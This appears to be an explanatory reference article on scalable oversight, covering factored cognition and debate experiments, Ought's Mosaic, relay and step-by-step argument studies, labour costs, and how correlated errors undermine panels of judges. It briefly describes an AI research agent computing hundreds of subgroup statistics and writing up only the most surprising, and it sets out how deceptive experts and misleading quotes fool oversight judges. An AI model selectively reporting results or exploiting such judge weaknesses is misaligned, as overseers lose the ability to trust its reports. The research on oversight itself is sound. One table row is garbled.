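# Human labour in factored cognition and human debate experiments: what was recorded and how it would scale

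## What is being counted, and why it matters

Factored cognition and debate are two proposed methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers a person cannot check directly. In factored cognition, many people or models each do a small piece of a large task and see little of the rest. In debate, two debaters defend opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The early papers on both date from 2018, when language models were too weak to argue a case, so for several years people did all the work of reading the texts, writing the arguments and judging them. Researchers recorded some of this labour as hours, pay, training time and disagreement between judges. Both methods are meant to let people supervise a large amount of machine work with a small amount of human judgement, and whether they can depends on how much judgement each verdict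 requires.

### Supervising work that nobody can check

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, which gets harder to give as tasks get harder. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person may be unable to make a robot do a backflip, but can still see whether it did one. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and feedback then starts to reward answers for looking right.

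*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. No instruction forbids this, and even an expert reading the finished paper would struggle to detect it.

The problem is usually called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human oversight effectively, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A count of human hours is relevant mainly to the 2016 definition, in which human attention is scarce.

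Ought, a non-profit research organisation, approached the problem by dividing the labour. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Every copy also has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described the pieces as mostly free of context, so that people who do not know the big picture can supervise them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a training method on the same principle that combines solutions to easy subproblems into a training signal for harder ones. Splitting up only the checking of an answer, and not its production, is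 called factored evaluation.

In debate, the debaters decide how to break the question down. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues considered whether this holds in any particular setting to be an empirical question.

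In 2018 nobody could test that claim with AI debaters. OpenAI wrote in *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the same proposal for general readers, that the language models of the day were not good enough for the task. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, learning how to run such debates well, and applying the lessons once models could argue. Ought had already taken a similar approach with two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, which supported no automation but let its researchers gather evidence while they worked out more complete systems.

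When humans stand in for AI debaters, they are on average no cleverer than the judge, so the experimenter has to create an expertise gap, a difference between what the debaters know and what the judge knows. Irving and colleagues proposed replacing better reasoning with greater knowledge by showing the debaters an image or a text and hiding it from the judge. This is an imperfect substitute, because a judge who has not read a story can still understand any sentence a debater quotes from it, whereas a judge facing a better reasoner may not follow the decisive step even when shown it. Creating the gap also adds labour, since the debaters must first do the reading.

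Experimenters test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert whom the experimenter has assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), on debates at New York University, used consultancy as the baseline. Julian Michael, who worked on those debates, pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time in either condition. Consultancy needs writing from one expert instead of two, so the comparison involves labour as well as accuracy.

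### One path through the tree

The main theoretical argument that debate saves human effort comes from Irving and colleagues, who illustrate it with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Each reply is one of many that could have been given, and each of those could be answered in many ways, so the full case for either destination is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone. The judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a debater with a better branch available would have taken it. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can guess from the result which is the better player, without being able to grade the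 moves.

Counting the judge's steps shows exactly how much work debate saves. Irving and colleagues use an example with prime numbers, and a small version works as follows. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. She must divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to 173, at least one of them is false. Bob names a false count, Alice divides that half in the same way, and after ten halvings a single number is left for the judge to test. The possible divisions form a binary tree of depth 10 with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, but the judge follows one path of 10 steps, checking a simple addition at each, and then examines one leaf. At depth 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves and 20 steps.

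*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures human effort as the number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In its construction, one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. If the computation has *s* logic gates, the judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to find the disputed gate and three more to check it. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this count grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's size, and it gives a figure of about 20 for an input of a million bits.

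These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the 2018 model also assumes that judges make no errors. A debater with ordinary powers might know that Alice's total is wrong but not which half contains the error. Li and colleagues calculate how likely a single path is to expose a false claim in that case. In their example, a claim is true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the papers she counted in favour, so he finds one she is wrong about with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Over *d* such levels, the guaranteed chance that one path ends at a falsehood falls to (1/4)ᵈ, and catching Alice reliably takes on the order of 4ᵈ runs, times a logarithmic factor. With 99 papers at each of three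 levels, 4³ is 64, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Each path ends in a human judgement, so 64 paths require far fewer judgements than the full tree but many more than a single path.

How much Bob must check also depends on how Alice argues. If she had claimed only 50 of the 99 papers, a single error would overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win outright if he can show that her case is this fragile.

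### From steps to hours

Counts of steps, bits and runs don't measure hours of human work. In the complexity theory behind these arguments, a judge may do anything that takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the material, so a judgement could take ten seconds or ten hours. This kind of theory describes how the work grows as questions get harder, and leaves out constant multipliers such as the number of judges at each step or the minutes each judge needs.

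Constant factors can reverse the ranking of two methods on small problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that each contested step in a debate takes five judges two hours each, while one person can check a leaf in three minutes. At depth 10, judging one path takes 100 hours and checking all 1,024 leaves takes 51. From depth 12, judging the path takes less time, at 120 hours against 205, and at depth 20 it takes 200 hours against more than 52,000. The growth rate determines which method needs less labour on large trees, but experiments with human participants seldom have enough labour for large trees.

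Irving and colleagues recognised how much human labour judging would take, and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. This reduces the number of debates that people judge, but not the hours spent on each one.

Studies have recorded these hours in different ways, some by the session, some by the judgement and some as a project total. To put them on one footing, this reference uses an accounting identity of its own, which does not come from any of the studies:

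labour per question = R/m + D·w + s·k·j + T/N

Labour per question means all the person-hours that go into one verdict. The table gives invented figures for a debate about a long report that the two debaters have read and the three judges have not.

| Term | What it counts | Invented values | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R/m | Total reading hours R, shared among the m questions on the same text | R = 3, m = 6 | 0.5 |
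| D·w | Number of debaters D, times the writing hours w of each | D = 2, w = 1 | 2.0 |
| s·k·j | Steps judged s, times judges per step k, times hours per judgement j | s = 4, k = 3, j = 0.25 | 3.0 |
| T/N | Training and management hours T, spread over all N questions in the project | T = 60, N = 120 | 0.5 |
| Sum | Labour per question | | 6.0 |

Reading and training take less time per question as more questions share them, but writing and judging recur for every question. If the experimenter in this example uses one judge instead of three, the total falls from six hours to four. If instead the debaters take twice as long to read, it rises by only half an hour. A depth argument like the one above concerns only *s*, not *k* or *j*.

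The same identity covers factored cognition if each piece of work counts as a step and there are no debaters. Ought's thought experiment, staffed by real people, would then use 101 workers for a quarter of an hour each, or about 25 hours, for one layer of assistants. A second layer would raise the total to 10,101 workers and about 2,525 hours. When people carry out the decomposition by hand, they have to work through every branch of the tree instead of a single path, which is why iterated amplification depends on training a model to take over the lower branches. The identity counts hours the same way whether the verdict was right or wrong, so the total needs to be reported with the judges' accuracy.

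Person-hours differ from both calendar time and money. Three judges working in parallel use three times the labour of one but may take no longer, while two debaters taking turns can spread two hours of writing over a week. An hour from a specialist costs more than an hour from a lay judge, and Irving and Askell warned that suitable expert debaters might be difficult or expensive to find. Wages have also changed since 2018, so it makes sense to count the hours before pricing them.

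### Pilots and production

The experiments were pilots, meant to test whether a method works. Production means using the method routinely to supply verdicts for training or monitoring deployed AI systems. Irving and Askell point out that an experimenter has to know the true answer to score the judge, yet debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, because developers could train directly on such a source if it existed. A pilot therefore needs hours of work that production would not, to find questions with agreed answers, prepare plausible false answers and defend them. Production also needs work that a pilot can skip, because without an answer key somebody must find another way to tell whether the judges are still getting it right.

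Scale also changes the shared terms. In the invented example, the 60 hours of training and management come to half an hour per question over 120 questions. Over 12,000 questions they would come to 18 seconds per question, but only if the same few people did all the work. A larger workforce needs its own training and managers, so T would rise with N.

No production figures exist for testing such projections. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous AI systems, calls it premature to rank debate against its alternatives for that purpose. When Michael gave his talk, models had already begun to replace human debaters, but he still expected debate to need many people. He compared the necessary investment to what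 developers already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

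## Ought's trees of questions, 2018–2020

Ought's experiments were among the first pilots to record hours. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports that by July 2018 the organisation had tried only informal tests, in which one person split up a question alone, and was planning a first trial with about five people. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants. Between those dates, it switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the checking of answers, partly because splitting up tasks took so much work.

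### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Ought's web app Mosaic showed each participant one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer the question in the workspace or write sub-questions for other people, whose answers then went back up the tree.

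The December edition of Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports about 50 hours of participants' time across the sessions, including some spent discussing strategy. It also gives the closest figure in Ought's updates to a time per question. A reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group factored it, or roughly twelve times as long. This is a loose minimum, because the sessions ended before most of the trees were finished and participants solved only a few of the problems they attempted. Ought did not specify whether the figure was elapsed time or the total working time of all participants. Total working time would mean 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds per question, while elapsed time would mean more labour, because several people were working in parallel.

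Ought had expected that a person could hand out the workspaces during a session, but this proved harder than it looked, and the multi-user sessions had to wait for an automatic scheduler. To save labour on the trees, Ought then introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly. This was sensible in an experiment, but because each oracle's answer replaced a whole branch of work, the labour needed for a complete tree was not measured.

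Ought also came to think that the 90-second limit made the problems harder than necessary, because people worked frantically. It began to favour limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace.

### The cost of handing work over

Over the same autumn, Ought tried a looser arrangement, a chain of people instead of a tree. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe programmers taking ten-minute turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. The first player saw only the problem, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player then took over both. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

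Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is 12 hours per solved problem, against the 20 to 90 minutes that Goldhaber and Evans estimated for one of their players working alone, but the comparison is unfair to the relay because most of the hours went into problems that nobody finished. Ought's slightly earlier count was 281 turns, or about seven turns and 70 minutes per problem, so the average problem received no more time than a single person might have needed. Some players could not have solved these problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than ordinary work, and noted that they had made no rigorous comparison.

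The individual chains show more clearly where the time went. Players solved the Prize Strings problem in three turns, each building quickly on the last. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players, or nearly seven hours, and failed. A one-line bug stayed in its code to the end, probably because ten minutes was too short for a newcomer to both understand the program and find the bug.

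One player described the same difficulty in a comment under the post. Some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the whole problem.

Time spent catching up can greatly lengthen a relay, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of productive work and each turn lasts ten minutes. If players spend five minutes of each turn catching up, the relay needs 12 turns, or two hours. If they spend eight minutes, it needs 30 turns, or five hours. If they spend all ten, it never finishes, however many people join. Good notes reduce the reading, but somebody has to write them, and in some chains players spent their turns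 tidying the document. The time per step, *j* in the identity for labour per question, therefore includes handing over, which takes up a larger share of each step when the steps are shorter.

A tree is supposed to avoid some of this, because each sub-question should make sense without the rest. The person who writes a sub-question then has to do the work of making it self-contained.

### From doing the task to checking the answer

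In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, its name for splitting up the task itself, to factored evaluation. Ought illustrated the difference in its October 2019 update. In factored generation, a participant has to list all the nouns in a sentence, while in factored evaluation, the participant chooses the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat".

Tree size was one of four reasons for the change. After a few experiments, Ought had found that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. Oracles could replace most of the branches, but someone still had to choose which ones to expand. If an adversary chose them to find where the method would fail, the experiment was already close to factored evaluation. Ought also reasoned that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and that it made little sense to rebuild from small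 pieces an answer that an expert could simply give. The last reason was that a choice between two answers can serve directly as a reward in machine learning, whereas a worked solution gives a model something to imitate but does not by itself measure how much worse a different attempt is.

The 2019 game used album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge received a question, such as what the reviewer thought of the album, and an answer from each of two experts who had read the review. One expert was honest, while the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly 100 words, and so could not read the whole review. The experts could quote from it, but the rules forbade them to lie about a quotation or its position in the text.

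The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started the same game again with a different judge, who decided which of the experts' two answers to that question was the honest one. This second judge could ask questions too, and so on down the tree, until a judge chose without asking any.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from 2019, gives an example about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert says the project could have worked and the other says it could not. The first judge, who has not read the Wikipedia article on the project, asks for the best argument in favour of the first answer, and then how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about strength and the two replies. Each step uses a new judge so that no one can piece the article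 together 650 characters at a time, which would defeat the test.

It also adds labour, because every question needs at least two answers and one judgement, and a judge who asks something must come back to read the result.

### Trees that did not finish

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, or about 2.5 hours each. This was about twenty times the weekly labour of the 2018 sessions, but less than four full-time jobs. Ought had advertised for contractors that summer at $25 an hour and expected them to want 5 to 20 hours a week, so the average participant was working less than Ought had expected.

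Ought reported weekly hours, but not the hours it took to resolve a question or the number of trees completed, so labour per question cannot be calculated from its totals. Ought also acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable, which required judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a strong malicious expert.

Ought published figures for one tree, which it called an extreme example. Over more than two months, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, and still no judge had selected an answer to the original question. That is about nine assignments per person and four or five per question, the latter being plausible given the answers, judgements and return visits that the game required. The length of an assignment is unknown. At ten minutes each, the tree would have taken about 33 hours of work, and at half an hour each, about 98.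 The two-month duration does not show which estimate is closer, because participants took their turns at whatever time of day suited them.

This tree took a lot of labour but was small compared with what the rules allowed. If every judge asks all six questions, the first layer has 6 sub-questions and the second has 36, for a total of 42. A third layer would bring the total to 258 and a fourth to 1,554. Ought's real trees may not have had this regular shape, but a group of 22 people could still get stuck at a size that the rules allowed within two layers. Splitting up the checking had not removed the problem that helped to end factored generation.

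Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers to questions off that path. The judge of the question above can then use those answers without anybody checking them. With four layers of questions, the game needs new judges for 4 sub-questions instead of up to 1,554. The experts still have to answer the questions they do not contest, so their work shrinks by less than the judges'.

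The idea is close to the single path in debate, and it moves much of the burden from the judges to the experts. The honest expert has to know which sub-question will expose the false answer and when a concession is harmless. Suppose the malicious expert misrepresents the reviewer's verdict on an album but describes every song correctly. The honest expert should concede the answers about the songs and contest the one about the verdict. If they contest a song instead, they may lose a case they would have won with a full tree. An honest expert who picks the right sub-question nine times in ten, and cannot recover from a wrong choice, will choose correctly at all three layers of a three-layer path only 73% of the time.

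The malicious expert must also have some reason to settle on a branch where the truth can come out. The theory of debate relies on strong debaters for this, but Ought's experts were people working a few hours a week on an unfamiliar game. Ought reported introducing the rule but gave no figures on how many trees finished under it or how often the honest expert won. The reduction in judgements can therefore be calculated, but the rule's effect on the number of wrong verdicts is unknown. Ought was also considering giving each sub-task to several people and taking a vote, which would add judgements back.

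### Strategies as a fixed cost

A judge with six questions and 650 characters needs a good idea of what to ask. Ought at first expected participants to work this out for themselves. It thought good strategies would emerge as more people played, as long as the game had clear rules and players learned whether they had won.

Participants found tactics, but many depended on the particular rules or on the text being a music review, whereas Ought wanted methods that would carry over to open-ended questions. Ought's own staff also found the problem difficult, and the organisation concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated time on it.

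The strategies that staff and collaborators had written down by then differed mainly in how much the experts had to do. In one, the judge split each answer into claims and requested evidence for each claim. In another, the experts stated probabilities, said which parts of each answer were likely to mislead, and supplied the evidence that would most help the judge. In a third, the experts first said what procedure the judge should use to decide, and the judge then followed it. In a fourth, the experts set out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before the checking began. Ought thought all of these were promising but none was sufficient on its own.

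Ought therefore changed the division of labour so that staff would design the strategies and participants would carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. A test that Ought (2020) published the following January used short arguments instead of the open-ended game. Ought had built its Mosaic software for factored generation, so it also needed a more flexible successor.

A count of participants' hours leaves out the time Ought's staff spent on strategies, for which Ought gave no figure. In the identity, this time belongs to T, with training and management. The only comparable figure in Ought's updates is for another project, an attempt to predict people's slow, careful judgements from their quick ones. One researcher had spent about 400 hours on it by mid-2018, for what Ought called relatively little scientific gain. At the rate of late 2019, all the participants together would have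 taken more than two and a half weeks to work 400 hours.

This much design time would hardly matter if one strategy served thousands of questions, but Ought's experience gives some reason to doubt that it would. Ought staff recalled on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022 that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. They could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they found it hard to tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it, and their findings seemed brittle and dependent on assumptions about the task. If a strategy for album reviews has to be redesigned for scientific papers, the design hours can be spread only across questions of the same kind.

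## Ought's test of arguments in small steps, 2020

In the 2019 games, judges had to write their own questions, and one tree ran for more than two months without a verdict. Ought then ran a narrower test, in which staff wrote out each argument in full beforehand and participants only judged its steps, one at a time. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020). Because experts and judges no longer had to wait for each other, nearly every tree reached a verdict, and Ought could count the judgements that led to each one.

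### From a film review to a verdict

For each trial, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. One expert read the whole review and wrote a "root claim" about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert could choose a true claim or a false one, but had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Either way, the expert then argued for it with subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be quotes chosen to show that a claim went beyond the text or that the first expert had taken a quote out of context.

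Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judge saw the claim alone. At depth 1 the judge also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2 there was a layer of subclaims between the root claim and the quotes, so a tree with three subclaims had four steps, one from the quotes to each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root claim.

A judge saw a single step, gave a probability from 0 to 100%, and wrote a short explanation. The judge estimated how likely the subclaim was, given the quotes, on the lower steps, and how likely the root claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true, on the top step. Nobody assessed the argument as a whole, whereas in debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge usually reads all of it.

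Ought used a fixed rule to turn these probabilities into a verdict. For each step, it took a chosen percentile of the judgements and compared it with a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails any threshold above that. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. This rule suited Ought, which was more concerned about false positives (false claims that pass) than false negatives (true claims that fail).

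Process reward models, which score each step of a machine's solution, still use a version of the rule. According to *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), they combine the scores by taking either the minimum or the product. The choice matters for long arguments, because twenty steps that each score 90% have a minimum of 90% but a product of 12%. With the minimum, a longer argument is at no disadvantage as long as the judges make no mistakes.

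### Thirty-two judgements a tree

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgements on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The participants made 2,722 judgements in all.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in 49 trees | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgements per step | 16.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Judgements per tree | 16.9 | 7.0 | 31.7 |

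The averages here come from dividing Ought's totals. Ought printed 18.86 judgements per step at depth 0, but its own totals don't support that figure. Depth 2 took about four and a half times as many judgements per claim as depth 1. About 30% of all the judgements were made at depth 0, whose only purpose was to check that judges could not guess the answer without evidence. A working system would not need this check.

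Ought did not report hours, though it thanked several participants for contributing "many hours". If a judgement with its written explanation took two minutes, an invented figure, a depth-2 tree would need about one hour of judging and the whole dataset about 91. At five minutes, also invented, the tree would need 2.6 hours and the dataset 227, or about a week and a half of all the labour that Ought's participants were supplying in late 2019. These totals exclude the experts' time. Two experts read the review and wrote for each tree, and because each review was used for only one claim, their reading time was not spread over several questions. The reviews were perhaps 5,000 characters long, which most people can read in about four minutes. The expertise gap was artificial, and the purpose of the work was to learn whether judges could do without the text.

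### Accuracy after fitting

At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

Results were better with evidence. Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that passed the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of passed claims that are true) above 80%. At depth 2, the best setting passed 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Precision was 0.91 and recall (the share of true claims that pass) was 0.42. Accuracy over all the trees was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

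The precision of 0.91 is based on only eleven trees. A standard 95% interval for ten successes out of eleven runs from roughly 60% to almost 100%, before any allowance for choosing the setting after seeing the data. The depth-0 results give a sense of how large that allowance should be. Ought ran the same search on judges who had seen no evidence and found a setting with perfect precision, because it passed only two claims and both happened to be true. Recall is a better sign that the depth-2 judges had learned something, since it was only 0.08 at depth 0.

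The figures also varied greatly with the setting Ought used. All four rows below use the same depth-2 judgements. The counts in the last three rows follow from the percentages Ought gave.

| Percentile and threshold | True claims passed, of 24 | False claims passed, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% (best fit) | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
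| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With seven or eight judges on a step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgement. The settings that worked best therefore came close to giving every judge a veto, and a claim survived only if hardly any of its 32 or so judgements fell below 23% or 29%. If each judgement met the threshold 97% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with 32 judgements would pass only 38% of the time. A step's chance of failing would also depend on its number of judges, which Ought had not kept constant. At the same rate, a sound step would fail 11% of the time with four judges and 26% with ten.

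Depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1, and Ought acknowledged that its results did not show whether the two depths differed. On all 51 trees, the best depth-1 setting passed 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.65. The comparison slightly favoured depth 2, because judges of the top step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while judges at depth 1 could read up to 200 characters of each kind of quote. The case for factored cognition depends on deeper trees answering questions that shallow ones cannot, but in this experiment the extra layer took four and a half times as much judging without a detectable gain in accuracy.

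### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Judges who saw the same step often gave very different probabilities, whereas Ought had expected occasional slips that ensembling would smooth out. The judges also tended to believe the claims, with average ratings mostly above 50% even for those that the experts had written to be false. Nearly every judge accepted certain true claims, but no false claim was rejected as widely. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, it found a step below 25% in nine of the false trees and one of the true trees. The judges could therefore tell false trees from true ones to some extent, but in most false trees they saw no step as very weak.

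Ought suspected that participants did not understand the task well enough, and proposed starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. It also reviewed the wrong verdicts by hand, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and listed nine false positives (one more than its percentages imply) and twelve false negatives.

In eight of the nine false positives, judges did not notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because a rebuttal had to be a quote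 from the review, and the review contained nothing about gaps in the argument.

Eight of the nine trees also had steps that Ought considered too complex, and these were mostly the same trees.

Other quotes were misleading without their context. For the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, the expert quoted the reviewer calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A judge who believed the claim was reasoning correctly from the text shown, because, as Ought explained, such a claim might be more than 60% likely given the quote alone but less than 10% likely given the whole text.

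Automated fact-checkers have the same difficulty. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes passages that support a claim until hidden context is taken into account, and treats this as a separate kind of failure that its method does not solve.

Experts' mistakes in writing claims, subclaims or quotes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives. Some root claims were not clearly true, and some subclaims were more specific than the argument needed. Adding judges cannot fix a badly built tree. The same problem arises when software builds the tree. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) warns that if a claim is decomposed wrongly, the verdict may be wrong even when every subclaim is checked perfectly.

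In six of the twelve cases, the evidence was real but indirect. One reviewer made a film sound good with a paragraph about its heroine's bad days, including a stranger at a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. The paragraph is warm overall, but almost no sentence in it would persuade a judge on its own that the reviewer liked the film.

### What a vote can repair

Some of this error was inconsistency between judges, which a vote can reduce. Suppose each judge is wrong about a step 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of its members are, with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. A majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the theorems that grew out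 of it, several of which conclude that many voters tend to decide better than a few. In its simple form, Condorcet's theorem requires each voter to be right more often than not and the voters' errors to be independent.

The weakest-step rule has the opposite effect, because one false alarm on any step makes the whole tree fail. If sound steps pass 95% of the time, again independently, a sound four-step tree passes 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time and a sound 20-step tree only 36%. The next table combines the two effects for judges who are each wrong 20% of the time. It uses simple majorities, which are easier to follow than Ought's percentiles.

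| Judges per step | Error on one step | Sound 4-step tree passes | Judgements | Sound 20-step tree passes | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 41% | 4 | 1% | 20 |
| 3 | 10% | 64% | 12 | 11% | 60 |
| 5 | 6% | 79% | 20 | 30% | 100 |
| 7 | 3% | 87% | 28 | 51% | 140 |
| 13 | 0.7% | 87% of the time only at 20 steps; 97% here | 52 | 87% | 260 |

With 13 judges on each step, a sound four-step tree passes 97% of the time and a sound 20-step tree 87%. A four-step tree reaches 87% with seven judges per step, so a tree with five times as many steps needs about nine times as many judgements (260 against 28) for the same result. A majority's error shrinks exponentially as judges are added, so the number of judges per step (*k* in the identity for labour per question) has to grow much more slowly than the number of steps (*s*).

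False claims are easier to handle under this rule. If a false claim depends on one unsound step, a majority of seven misses that step 3% of the time, and a false alarm on any other step also leads to the claim's rejection. Longer trees cause more true claims to be rejected without causing more false ones to be accepted, which fits the high precision and low recall of Ought's best settings.

### Errors that judges share

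All of this assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which isn't true when the quotes in Ought's trees are misleading. Every judge of the step about the activists saw the same few words and none had read the review, so another judge would probably have made the same mistake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one step in eight is misleading and each judge gets it wrong 90% of the time, while each judge gets the other steps wrong 10% of the time. The average error is still 20%. A majority vote of three judges is now wrong 14.6% of the time, of five judges 13.1%, and of seven judges 12.7%. Adding more judges never brings the error below 12.5%, because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading steps.

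*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error approaches the probability of a situation in which the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared difficulty is therefore harmless in the limit if the average voter remains more likely to be right than wrong. For example, if irony in a quote lowers everybody's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the majority is still almost certain to be right with enough judges, but it needs more of them. If the irony lowers accuracy to 40%, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

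Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the invented example ρ is about 0.44, so seven judges carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Ought did not publish this correlation for its participants, so the figures here come from language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting five smaller models in two ways each, and found them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different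 companies were right far more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Models with similar training may share more mistakes than people do, so these numbers can't be applied to Ought's judges. They do show that correlation can stay strong even when a panel is deliberately mixed. Hossain and colleagues caution that an effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

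Unanimity is also less reassuring when judges' errors are correlated. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a moderate correlation this rises to about one in 2,000, and with a strong one to about one in 66. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that if judges' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality. Ought's false positives suggest how errors might become correlated in this way, since a well-chosen misleading quote can mislead every judge.

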